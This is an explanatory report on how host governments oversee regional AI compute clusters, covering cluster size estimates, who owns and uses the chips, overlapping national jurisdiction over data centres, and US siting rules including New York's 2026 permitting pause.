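# How Host Governments Oversee Regional AI Compute Clusters

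## What is a regional AI compute cluster, and who is responsible for overseeing it?

An AI compute cluster is a large group of specialised chips, networked to work together on one job, in a single data centre or several linked ones. Technology companies use clusters to build AI models and run them for customers. These data centres tend to be concentrated in a few places, such as Northern Virginia, parts of Texas and the Malaysian state of Johor, and each concentration is a regional cluster. A host government is any government whose territory includes the cluster, from a county board to a national ministry. Host governments decide whether a data centre is built and on what terms it gets electricity. Some also want a say in who uses the chips.

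How large and how close together the sites must be depends on the definition. In IEA (2026), the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, counts data centres as a cluster if their designed capacity totals at least 500 megawatts (MW) within a radius of 100 km. This definition covers data centres of every kind. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI sites from satellite images and permits, uses a smaller unit, the AI data centre, which consists of one or more buildings, generally less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or an operator and run chips specialised for AI. A regional cluster can therefore contain dozens of sites with unrelated owners.

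### From the chip to the grid connection

The basic part of a cluster is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia or a custom design such as Google's TPU. These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Technicians mount several chips in a server and stack the servers in a rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, where fast links let the chips act as one computer.

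AI server racks draw far more power than they did a few years ago. According to the IEA, a rack of Nvidia's 2020 generation held 32 chips of about 400 watts each and drew around 13 kilowatts in total. A rack of Blackwell chips, the current generation when the agency published its figures in April 2026, holds 72 chips of 1,000 watts each and draws 130 kilowatts, including ordinary processors, storage and networking. Nvidia's announced Rubin design will reach 600 kilowatts, which the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* compares to the peak demand of 65 households. Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, so cooling capacity has to increase with power use. The site also needs a high-voltage connection to the public grid, its own generators, or both.

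The industry states a site's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW) because power is what limits it. The figure may refer to IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI calculates total facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. A site whose computing hardware needs 100 MW would therefore need about 120 to 140 MW in total at its peak.

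Analysts also measure a cluster's size by its chips. Because chips differ in performance, they convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. Megawatts and H100-equivalents can rank the same sites differently, as Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known AI data centres by IT power show.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power in operation (MW) | H100-equivalents |
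|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Abilene provides about a quarter more computing than New Carlisle with a fifth less power. A government that records only megawatts will know how much power a site needs from the grid but have, at best, a rough idea of how much it can compute.

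All these numbers are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI reports that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW could well be anywhere from about 700 to 1,400 MW. The figures also change quickly. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Its newer figure is 300 MW higher, because of new hardware, a revised estimate or both.

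### Training, running and distance from users

Developers train a model by repeatedly passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so they sit close together. But no customer is waiting for an answer during training, so the site can be a continent away from the model's future users.

When a finished model is run, which engineers call inference, a user is often waiting for the result. Older data centres were therefore built near their users to keep delays short. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from these dispersed sites to concentrated clusters of AI infrastructure. Much inference can still run far from users, because a signal crosses a continent by optical fibre in tens of milliseconds, while a chatbot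 takes seconds to write a reply. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may run for hours with nobody watching. This flexibility matters because inference already uses more energy than training, according to the IEA.

In practice, the freedom to build anywhere is limited. The IEA examined 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, designed for 600 MW to 5 GW each, and found that 19 were within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. A host government also cannot assume that a remote campus is for training, because one data centre can serve many users at once and handle both training and inference.

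### Why the sites gather in a few regions

According to the IEA, data centres cluster because of local demand for computing, fibre networks, a sturdy grid, skilled workers, and tax and other incentives. Earlier sites attract later ones because the fibre is already in the ground. In Northern Virginia, which the agency calls the world's most significant area for data centre development, nearly every project in the pipeline is inside or next to the existing cluster. In Texas, by contrast, most new capacity will form new clusters near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin, where developers find land and competitively priced power, and some will be built further out, close to energy sources.

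Analysts disagree about which of these reasons matters most. Chen and colleagues rank renewable energy, networks, cool climates and stable policy near the top, but find that priorities differ between firms. Microsoft and Oracle follow tax incentives and favourable regulation, while Google and Meta look for renewable power and good connections. The researchers used language models to extract these factors from company reports, policy documents and news coverage, and companies have their own reasons for talking about clean energy in public. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses a financial model of a 100 MW site in ten countries. It concludes that how soon the chips are running after approval matters more to returns than cheap power or tax relief. Land and labour costs have little effect in the model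 because IT equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost and sells at similar prices everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are contestable, but the model helps explain why developers return to places where grid connections and permits have come through before.

Clustering will probably increase. About 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in clusters today, by the IEA's definition, and the share will pass 65% when the sites now under construction open. Including every announced project would raise it above 70%. The Middle East and Africa have so far been exceptions to this pattern.

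### Where the computing is

Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, with China second at 15%. This estimate is the source of the often repeated three-quarters figure, but the underlying dataset covered only some 10 to 20% of the world total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who reused the data, warned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also put the US share of high-performance AI compute at around 75% for 2025, and the European Union's at less than 5%. They add that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

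The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI, which used customs records in October 2026 to track the chips themselves. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies more on weaker ones. The drop from 75% to 72% does not indicate American decline, because the first estimate measures known clusters and the second measures flows of chips, and the half-year share is higher than both.

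Individual sites follow a similar pattern. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the 60 largest AI data centres, running or under construction, in July 2026. Within the United States, Epoch AI covers 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Its sites abroad include two in and around Johor Bahru, both run by DayOne. Epoch AI's count understates Virginia's importance because it concentrates on AI sites of roughly 100 MW or more that opened in 2024 or later, and much of Northern Virginia's capacity is older or more general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this total includes ordinary data centres and is a poor guide to AI capacity.

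Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government outside the United States that hosts a large site will therefore often deal with a foreign owner.

### Operating capacity and announced capacity

Far more AI data centre capacity has been announced than built. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and overhead, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. These figures are maximums, since the sites' average use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA's November 2026 outlook lists 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. The two lists do not cover exactly the same sites, but the gap between them roughly indicates how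 much capacity is still planned or under construction.

Some planned sites are more certain to be built than others. Epoch AI includes a future site only when construction has started and completion is a real prospect. By that standard, the largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028, followed by the full build-out of New Carlisle at 1,925 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico at 1,750 MW. Requests for a grid connection are much weaker evidence that a site will be built. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users, about three quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA cites this queue as a reason not to infer future demand from a project pipeline, since some of the requests may be speculative.

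Still, a firm plan can become a running site within a year. In December 2025, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or just over 200 MW, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That capacity has since quadrupled. Host governments can negotiate over announced capacity, but it doesn't draw power or run AI models until it is operating.

### The parties at one site

One company rarely owns every part of a large data centre, from the land to the software. The table lists the usual parties and the part of government that most often deals with each, though arrangements vary by country and one company may fill several roles.

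| Party | Part at the site | Government body that usually deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Sells or leases the plot | Local planning authority |
| Building owner | Puts up the halls, the cooling and the power equipment | Local building office; state, provincial or national environmental agency; tax authority |
| Operator | Runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it | Environmental agency; in some countries a digital or investment ministry |
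| Tenant | Rents space or chips | Often none on account of the site |
| End user | Runs the AI work, perhaps from another country | Often none locally; the user's home government |
| Chip supplier | Designs and sells the chips | Export control agency of the supplying country |
| Utility | Delivers grid power | State, provincial or national energy regulator |

SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page lists four users: SpaceXAI itself, the AI developers Anthropic and Reflection, and the coding company Cursor. Most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page. Fairwater Atlanta may involve an even longer chain of companies. *Every data center we're tracking*, a third-party tracker, describes it as a site built by the data centre company QTS, with Microsoft as tenant, "possibly" to supply computing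 to OpenAI. A county planning office is unlikely to know who uses the computing at a site when people who track data centres closely can't confirm it.

The parties may also answer to different countries. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the activities of firms headquartered in a country from activities that take place on its soil. Switzerland's companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain and its territory hosts one, while Vietnam's companies hold one and its territory hosts four. A government's options depend on which link it has, and neither gives it control by itself. The host of a foreign-owned cluster has the territorial link, so it can refuse a permit, but the company's directors, and perhaps all its customers, are subject to other countries' laws.

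### Overseeing the building and overseeing the computing

Oversight can mean two different jobs. Facility oversight treats the data centre as a large industrial building and covers its land, power, water, noise and exhaust fumes. Local and regional authorities did this for factories and warehouses long before AI. Computing oversight covers who uses the chips, from where and for what purpose. It would include finding out whether a tenant is renting chips on behalf of a company that export controls bar from buying them, or whether someone is training a model that could help in a cyberattack.

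The information for the two jobs comes from different places. Epoch AI's methods are a fair test of how much an outsider can find out, since the group has no power to demand answers. Its analysts count cooling units in satellite pictures, fly drones over some sites and read the permits that companies must file with local authorities. From this they can estimate a site's power and follow its construction. But Epoch AI says in its methodology that it may remain unclear who owns the chips and who uses the data centre. Permits sometimes help, but they are meant to describe buildings and equipment, and no one has to file a new one when a tenant hands its chips over to a different customer.

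An energy regulator can know to the megawatt how much power a cluster draws without knowing what the power is for. In an IEA example, people put 10 billion questions a day to AI models, roughly the volume of all internet searches, and each question uses a generous 1 watt-hour. That comes to about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the 485 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used in 2025. Most of the planned capacity must therefore be for other uses, such as training, video generation or AI agents. None of the companies that publish their energy use per question has said how it will divide the capacity among these uses.

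The two kinds of oversight overlap in places. A site's power supply limits how much computing it can do, and an inspector could count its chips. Because the chips work in step, an AI data centre's power demand can also rise or fall by tens of megawatts in under a second, which gives a grid operator good reason to record it. But these swings occur both when companies train models and when they run them, so even a detailed power record may not be enough to tell which they are doing.

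## What legal authority does a government have over a cluster on its soil?

International law gives a government authority over everything that happens on its territory, including inside a data centre. It also lets other governments regulate their own citizens and companies abroad. A cluster with a foreign operator therefore falls under at least two legal systems, and a foreign tenant can add a third.

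### Territory and nationality

Lawyers call a country's legal authority its jurisdiction. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) traces the two main grounds for jurisdiction to two features of a state, its defined territory and its permanent population. Under the territorial principle, a government has jurisdiction over the people, property and activities within its borders. For a cluster, that means the building, the chips, the staff on site and the computing itself, whoever owns or uses them. Under the nationality principle, a government may regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they are.

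A company's nationality can be hard to determine because governments use different tests. Many common-law countries use the place of incorporation, many civil-law countries use the location of the company's seat, and some governments consider who controls the company for some purposes. An American cloud company's subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is Malaysian under the first test but American under a test of control. The United States has previously tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from exporting to third countries, and Oxman describes the protests that followed in Europe and Latin America.

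A government may also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has a "substantial effect" at home, in the wording of an American legal restatement reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*. If someone used a cluster in Johor to attack a hospital network in Germany, Germany could prosecute on this ground.

These grounds can all apply to the same data centre. Some lawyers argue that the territorial claim should come first when two claims conflict, but governments often ignore that argument. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) finds too little consistent practice to say that customary international law obliges governments to weigh each other's interests. He thinks broader principles such as non-intervention should still restrain them.

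Under international law, it mostly doesn't matter which part of a government acts. National law determines whether a county, a province or a ministry holds a given power. A host can also agree to give up part of its authority, as it does with a data embassy, which is a site it places partly under another country's law.

### Legal claims and actual control

Jurisdiction comes in three kinds: the authority to make law, to apply it through courts and tribunals, and to compel people to obey it. A government can often make law for its companies' conduct abroad, but its agents may not arrest someone, seize property or perform any other governmental act in another country without that country's consent. Otherwise, it has to enforce its law through whatever is within its own borders, such as the companies' head offices, bank accounts and licences.

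A government can have a claim on a data centre without controlling it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments. It also depends on what the government wants to do.

A government can compel data only from someone who can retrieve it. Engineers at an operator's head office may be able to copy files from a server on another continent, so a foreign government can sometimes get the data without access to the site. The host government could seize the same server and still be unable to read the files if the tenant had encrypted them and kept the keys.

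To stop a job, a government needs someone with administrative access, who may be in another country, or someone who can cut the power. The host government can always have the power cut, though doing so may also stop other tenants' work. Only the host has the right to seize the chips, unless it lets another government's officers in.

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, meaning the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A host government can have legal sovereignty over a cluster but very little operational sovereignty.

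### The argument that hosting gives leverage

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) makes the best-known case for the host's authority. It argues that computing hardware is large, visible and always has a physical location, and that territorial jurisdiction is the most enforceable kind. Small states have this jurisdiction as well as large ones, so hosting could give some influence to countries without the big AI developers of the United States or a market those developers need, such as the European Union's. Such a country could, for instance, require an audit of the algorithms and data before allowing a training run.

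To find out which countries were in this position, the researchers took a census of cloud regions in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, which a customer selects when renting computing. The researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of these 101 regions and the United States had 22, but of the nine regions with the H100, then the most powerful chip, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

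The researchers sorted countries by the best chip on offer.

| Group | Members in October 2023 | Best chips available | Leverage, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | United States, China and 15 others, including Singapore, India and the UK | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Can set conditions on training |
| Compute South | 13 countries, including Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil | V100 (2017) | Can set conditions on which models run locally |
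| Compute Desert | All other countries, including the United Arab Emirates | None of the five | Depend on computing under foreign jurisdiction |

Governments have less leverage than the last column suggests. A Compute South government can keep a model off local servers, but residents may still use it on servers abroad. Compute North governments have a similar problem with training. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs to American cloud regions without much loss of performance, so a developer who disliked a host's audit could often train elsewhere.

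The census also recorded which types of chips each region had but not how many, so a region with a handful of A100s counted the same as one with thousands. The cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the interviewees would or could supply them. The census omitted Google's own chips, as well as private clusters, which now include some of the largest AI sites in the world.

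### How the map has changed

The map shows the situation in October 2023, and parts of it are badly out of date. Malaysia then had a single region with V100s, while Johor now has two of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and none of the five chips, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 GW of announced capacity there, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 5 GW in India.

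The same team repeated the census in 2025 with nine providers, adding three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one. Argentina, Chile and Peru had qualified in 2023 with V100s, so a country can apparently drop off the list as its chips age or the criteria tighten.

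The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since automated the method, as its *AI compute* page describes. Its programs query cloud providers' systems and grade each location by its best chip. The top grade includes both the A100 and Nvidia's much newer B300, so a location with a few six-year-old A100s can get the same grade as a modern training cluster. Like the census, the OECD data can show whether a host has any territorial claim over AI computing, but not how much computing the claim covers.

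### Who operates the data centres

Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledged that their 2024 study left out the nationality of the cloud companies. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) proposes three levels of "compute sovereignty": how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can do well on one level and badly on another. If sovereignty requires both local sites and domestic cloud companies, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries in the 2025 census qualify.

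Richardson and colleagues examined the second level in much more detail. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 projects in 123 countries. These include supercomputers and government clouds, and some were only planned. The researchers started with an AI search tool, read the underlying news reports and announcements themselves, and recorded 26 variables for each project, including its operator and cost. The projects represent $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024.

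| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, other than Chinese | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because their projects are much larger. The paper concludes that building data centres at home doesn't guarantee sovereignty, since the operator's home government may also have a claim on them. Its estimate that about 53% of the investment is foreign-operated comes from adding the American and Chinese figures. But most of the Chinese value is inside China, where a Chinese operator isn't foreign. Chinese companies account for only 1% of the investment elsewhere,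 so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

The largest gap in the data is that some projects have no identified operator. American companies' share of investment would be 48% if they ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Their share is 75% among projects with a known operator, but those projects may not be typical, because a famous American company is more likely to appear in the news than a local one.

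Money is also an imperfect measure of computing. It works fairly well for new AI sites, where most of the money goes to IT equipment. But the dataset goes back to 2008, and a dollar spent on chips in 2024 bought far more computing than one in 2014. Its figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and many projects had no published cost.

A separate source, the 2025 Oxford census, gives a figure close to the 56% for AI investment. US companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, and only 26 of the 132 were in the United States. At least 61 of the 106 regions elsewhere, or 58%, therefore had an American operator. This count covers only nine big providers and ignores the size of each region. American companies' share may have grown since then, as the five largest US owners' share of the world's AI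 compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They take the 54% on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The 54% figure needs care because it comes from a count of the biggest cloud companies' data centres, including those that do little AI work. Epoch AI's shares for AI chips alone are 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. With those shares, the total would be about 82% if American operators ran nothing in China and 56% of the capacity outside both countries. Most of that total is capacity on American soil, and only about 10 percentage points come from American operators abroad.

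Another weakness is that the researchers use "operator" for two different kinds of company. They count any company that runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it, and their list includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers with their own servers. A cloud company can usually cut off a customer or copy its stored files. A landlord like Equinix can lock customers out and cut the power, but it may have no access to their data. A government with legal authority over an operator could therefore do quite different things depending on which kind of company it is.

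### Laws that reach data held abroad

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018, is the best-known example of a government claiming authority over the operator. It followed a dispute over a customer's data that Microsoft had stored on a server in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for the data in a drug case, but Microsoft refused to hand it over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed with the company. In a ruling held by the National Security Archive, the court noted that warrants traditionally let officers seize things only in the United States and areas it controls. The government argued that no officer would go to Ireland, since Microsoft would fetch the data.

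Congress sided with the government while the case was before the Supreme Court, adding a section to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. The section requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is in the United States or abroad. It applies to companies that offer communications, storage or processing to the public. A company that rents out AI chips appears to be covered, but one that uses a cluster only for its own models probably isn't.

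The US CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation in Europe suggests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that a US court must already have jurisdiction over the company, and that investigators who want the content of communications must show a judge probable cause of a specific crime. The department has an interest in making the law sound ordinary, but it cites 16 other countries, including France, Ireland and Brazil, that claim similar powers over data stored abroad. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 members, requires its members to have such powers. The act does not let American officials stop a training run or seize a chip abroad.

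As a result, a host government can't promise that data in an American-run cluster is beyond the US government's reach. According to *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter ciphertalk, Microsoft's French subsidiary admitted under oath to the French Senate in June 2025 that it couldn't promise this either. The location guarantees that cloud companies now sell don't solve the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes tools from Amazon, Google and Anthropic that keep a customer's AI processing within a chosen area, but a US company still runs them.

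When the host's law forbids a disclosure that US law requires, the operator has to break one of the two laws. American judges are supposed to weigh both countries' interests. The CLOUD Act also lets governments agree in advance to lift these legal barriers. Lawfare reports that an agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and one with Australia in 2024. These agreements also help foreign governments get data from US companies. British authorities had sent American providers 20,142 requests by October 2024, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*. Talks with the EU froze after a series of disputes in 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026).

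A host government can instead keep foreign operators out of sensitive work. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act does this through four tiers that require more European ownership and local hosting as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

### An example with four governments

Suppose a Singaporean company runs a data centre in Johor. It owns the American-designed chips, employs the staff directly and does no business in the United States. A Chinese AI developer rents 5,000 of the chips and controls them from Shanghai. The table applies the general rules of jurisdiction and assumes that each country's own laws grant the power in question.

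| Government | Basis of its claim | What it can lawfully order | What it can enforce by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory | The operator must hand over records, preserve the servers or cut off the tenant | Search the site, seize the servers, cut the power, penalise local staff |
| Singapore | The operator's nationality | The operator must produce records or stop serving the tenant, even in Malaysia | Fine the company, act against its directors and assets in Singapore |
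| China | The tenant's nationality | The tenant must stop the job or hand over its model and data | Penalise the tenant's staff and seize its assets in China |
| United States | The chips' origin, through export rules | The chip supplier must follow licence conditions; how far they bind the chips' later owner is open to dispute | Penalise the supplier, block further sales, act against assets in the United States |

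Malaysia has the widest powers of the four and is the only one that can enter the building. But if the developer has already copied its half-trained model to Shanghai, seizing the servers won't recover that copy. Malaysia would also need China's help to question the engineers who wrote the code.

Singapore could probably stop the job sooner. If the operator's head office manages the servers remotely, Singapore could order that office to end the job, which could take minutes and wouldn't require sending officials into Malaysia. Malaysia might object and forbid the company to comply. Several governments have passed laws of this kind, which Oxman calls blocking statutes, against American economic rules. The operator would then have to choose which government to disobey, and its staff and chips in Johor would give it a strong reason to obey Malaysia.

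China can give orders to the tenant but has no claim on the operator. If China wanted the run to continue but Malaysia cut the power, the run would end. The United States has the weakest claim under the traditional principles, since the site, the operator and the tenant are all foreign. Its influence comes from the supplier and from the operator's wish to buy more chips.

These answers would change with the corporate structure, even if the chips, building and tenant stayed the same. If the Singaporean company ran the site through a Malaysian subsidiary, Malaysia could claim jurisdiction by both territory and nationality, while Singapore would have to act through the parent company. If the operator were American, the United States could use the CLOUD Act to demand the Chinese developer's stored files from the operator's head office.

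## How do governments decide where clusters may be built?

A host government has the most control over a cluster before construction starts, because the developer still needs its permission. Its zoning, environmental and planning rules, together called siting rules, determine where developers may build. In the United States, counties and cities usually handle zoning, and states issue many of the environmental permits. The federal government gets involved mainly when a project needs federal land, money or permits.

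### The steps of an approval

A typical American project goes through the steps below. The order varies, and some steps run at the same time.

| Step | What happens | Can the government still refuse or add conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning by right | Planning staff check the plans against written rules | Only if the plans break a rule |
| Zoning by special permission | A board or council decides whether the project suits the site | Yes, both |
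| Environmental assessment | An agency studies the likely harm and ways to reduce it | Yes, through the permits that depend on the study |
| Environmental permits | Officials set limits on air pollution, water use and discharges | Yes, within environmental law |
| Public hearing | Residents comment before officials vote | Yes, in the vote that follows |
| Building permit | Inspectors check the plans and the building against safety codes | Only for breaches of the code |
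| Appeal | A court or higher authority reviews the decision | The reviewer can cancel it or send it back |

Where a cluster may be built depends mostly on how the local zoning code treats data centres. A zoning code divides a county into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If data centres are on a district's list, a developer can build by right, meaning staff must approve any plan that meets the rules on matters such as height and distance from neighbours. If the code requires special permission, elected officials or a zoning board decide each case and can bargain over the terms. If the code doesn't allow data centres on the site, the developer must request a rezoning, which officials have wide freedom to refuse. Loudoun County, at the centre of the Northern Virginia cluster, ended by-right approval in March 2025, so its board now votes on new proposals.

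A project may also need separate environmental permits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among them. Some of these are discretionary, so officials have some freedom to refuse them. Officials can also attach conditions, such as a limit on how often the operator may run its backup generators. Noise limits usually come from the local zoning decision or a noise ordinance. In March 2026, South Dakota passed a law on water use. According to Thompson and Richesin (2026), analysts at S&P Global, an operator must tell local water providers before it opens how much water it expects to use. A state board then sets a limit, and the operator reports its use twice a year.

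Officials must hold the public hearing but are not bound by what the public asks for. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* gives the example of a 40,000-acre data centre project in Box Elder County, Utah, on a site more than twice the size of Manhattan. County commissioners voted unanimously in spring 2026 to advance the project despite local protests.

After the vote, a developer can appeal against a refusal and neighbours can challenge an approval. Courts mostly check whether officials followed the law and let them judge the project's merits, but a missed procedural step can be enough to overturn an approval. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, an enormous data centre campus planned for Prince William County, because the county hadn't advertised the hearing properly.

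In England, which has no American-style zoning, a large data centre needs planning permission for its particular site. Ministers can overrule a local council, as they did when they approved a 90 MW data centre near London. They required no environmental impact assessment, relying instead on the developer's commitments to limit the harm, which were not yet binding. The government later conceded that it had made a serious logical error, and in January 2026 the High Court allowed a judicial review to go ahead, according to Financier Worldwide's *Gigawatts and gridlock* (2026). The article, written by lawyers, predicts that campaign groups will bring more such cases.

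If an approval survives its appeals and the developer starts building, officials can generally enforce the conditions they set but can't add new ones. This is one reason governments sometimes pause all approvals while they rewrite their rules.

### New York's pause

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approvals or construction. In May 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" on data centres, but on 14 July she signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide moratorium in the country. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reports that she cited the scale of the 30 applications then pending and wanted to "step back and let the state take control".

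An executive order signed by New York Governor Kathy Hochul stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from deciding on discretionary permits to build or expand data centers of 50 MW or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed end date. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of the industry, which Hochul expects to take about a year. News coverage, such as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), described the order as a halt of up to one year for these projects.

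Quite a few projects can go ahead during the pause. Applications that the environmental department had declared complete before 14 July continue under the old rules, as do projects that need only local permits. The order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, including Empire AI, the state's own computing consortium. The pause doesn't affect the more than 130 data centres already operating in New York unless they want to expand and need a new state permit.

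The study is a "generic" environmental impact statement, which means that it covers the whole industry instead of one project. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) lists what officials must assess:

- energy demand
- water use and water quality
- air quality
- noise
- whether disadvantaged communities suffer more than others.

They must also take public comments and hold a hearing. Separately, the order required the state's development agency to advise local governments on what to ask of developers. The agency suggested asking for local benefits worth $1 million per megawatt. A working group will consider grid connections and who should pay for them.

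It isn't clear how much construction the pause is holding up. The order cites nearly 12 GW of requests in the grid connection queue as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of which arrived in 2025. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centres in the queue, totalling 9,682 MW. As in Texas, some of these projects may never be built.

### The stricter bill

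New York's legislature passed its own moratorium bill in June, before Hochul acted. According to Foley & Lardner, a member of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with lawmakers continued.

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) would, for one year, bar the environmental department from issuing any new approval to a data centre of 20 MW or more. It counts together all the facilities one owner controls at the same site, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into small buildings. Sites already under construction would be exempt.

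The bill's permanent rules go further than the order. The developer of a large site would have to hold and pay for an in-person hearing in the host community at least three months before the site gets a permit. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected energy and water use and any public subsidies. Sites of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. Large sites would also pay for local improvements such as heat pumps, drinking water systems and noise reduction, and would have separate electricity and water rates.

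Whether the threshold is 20 or 50 MW makes little difference for large AI clusters, because most of those that Epoch AI tracks are 100 MW or more. The lower threshold mainly adds smaller and regional data centres.

A bigger problem is that the bill's moratorium would end after one year, while the environmental department would have 18 months to publish its final report. The state might have to resume issuing permits six months before it had the findings. Under Hochul's order, the pause can't end before the study does, but a slow agency could extend the pause indefinitely.

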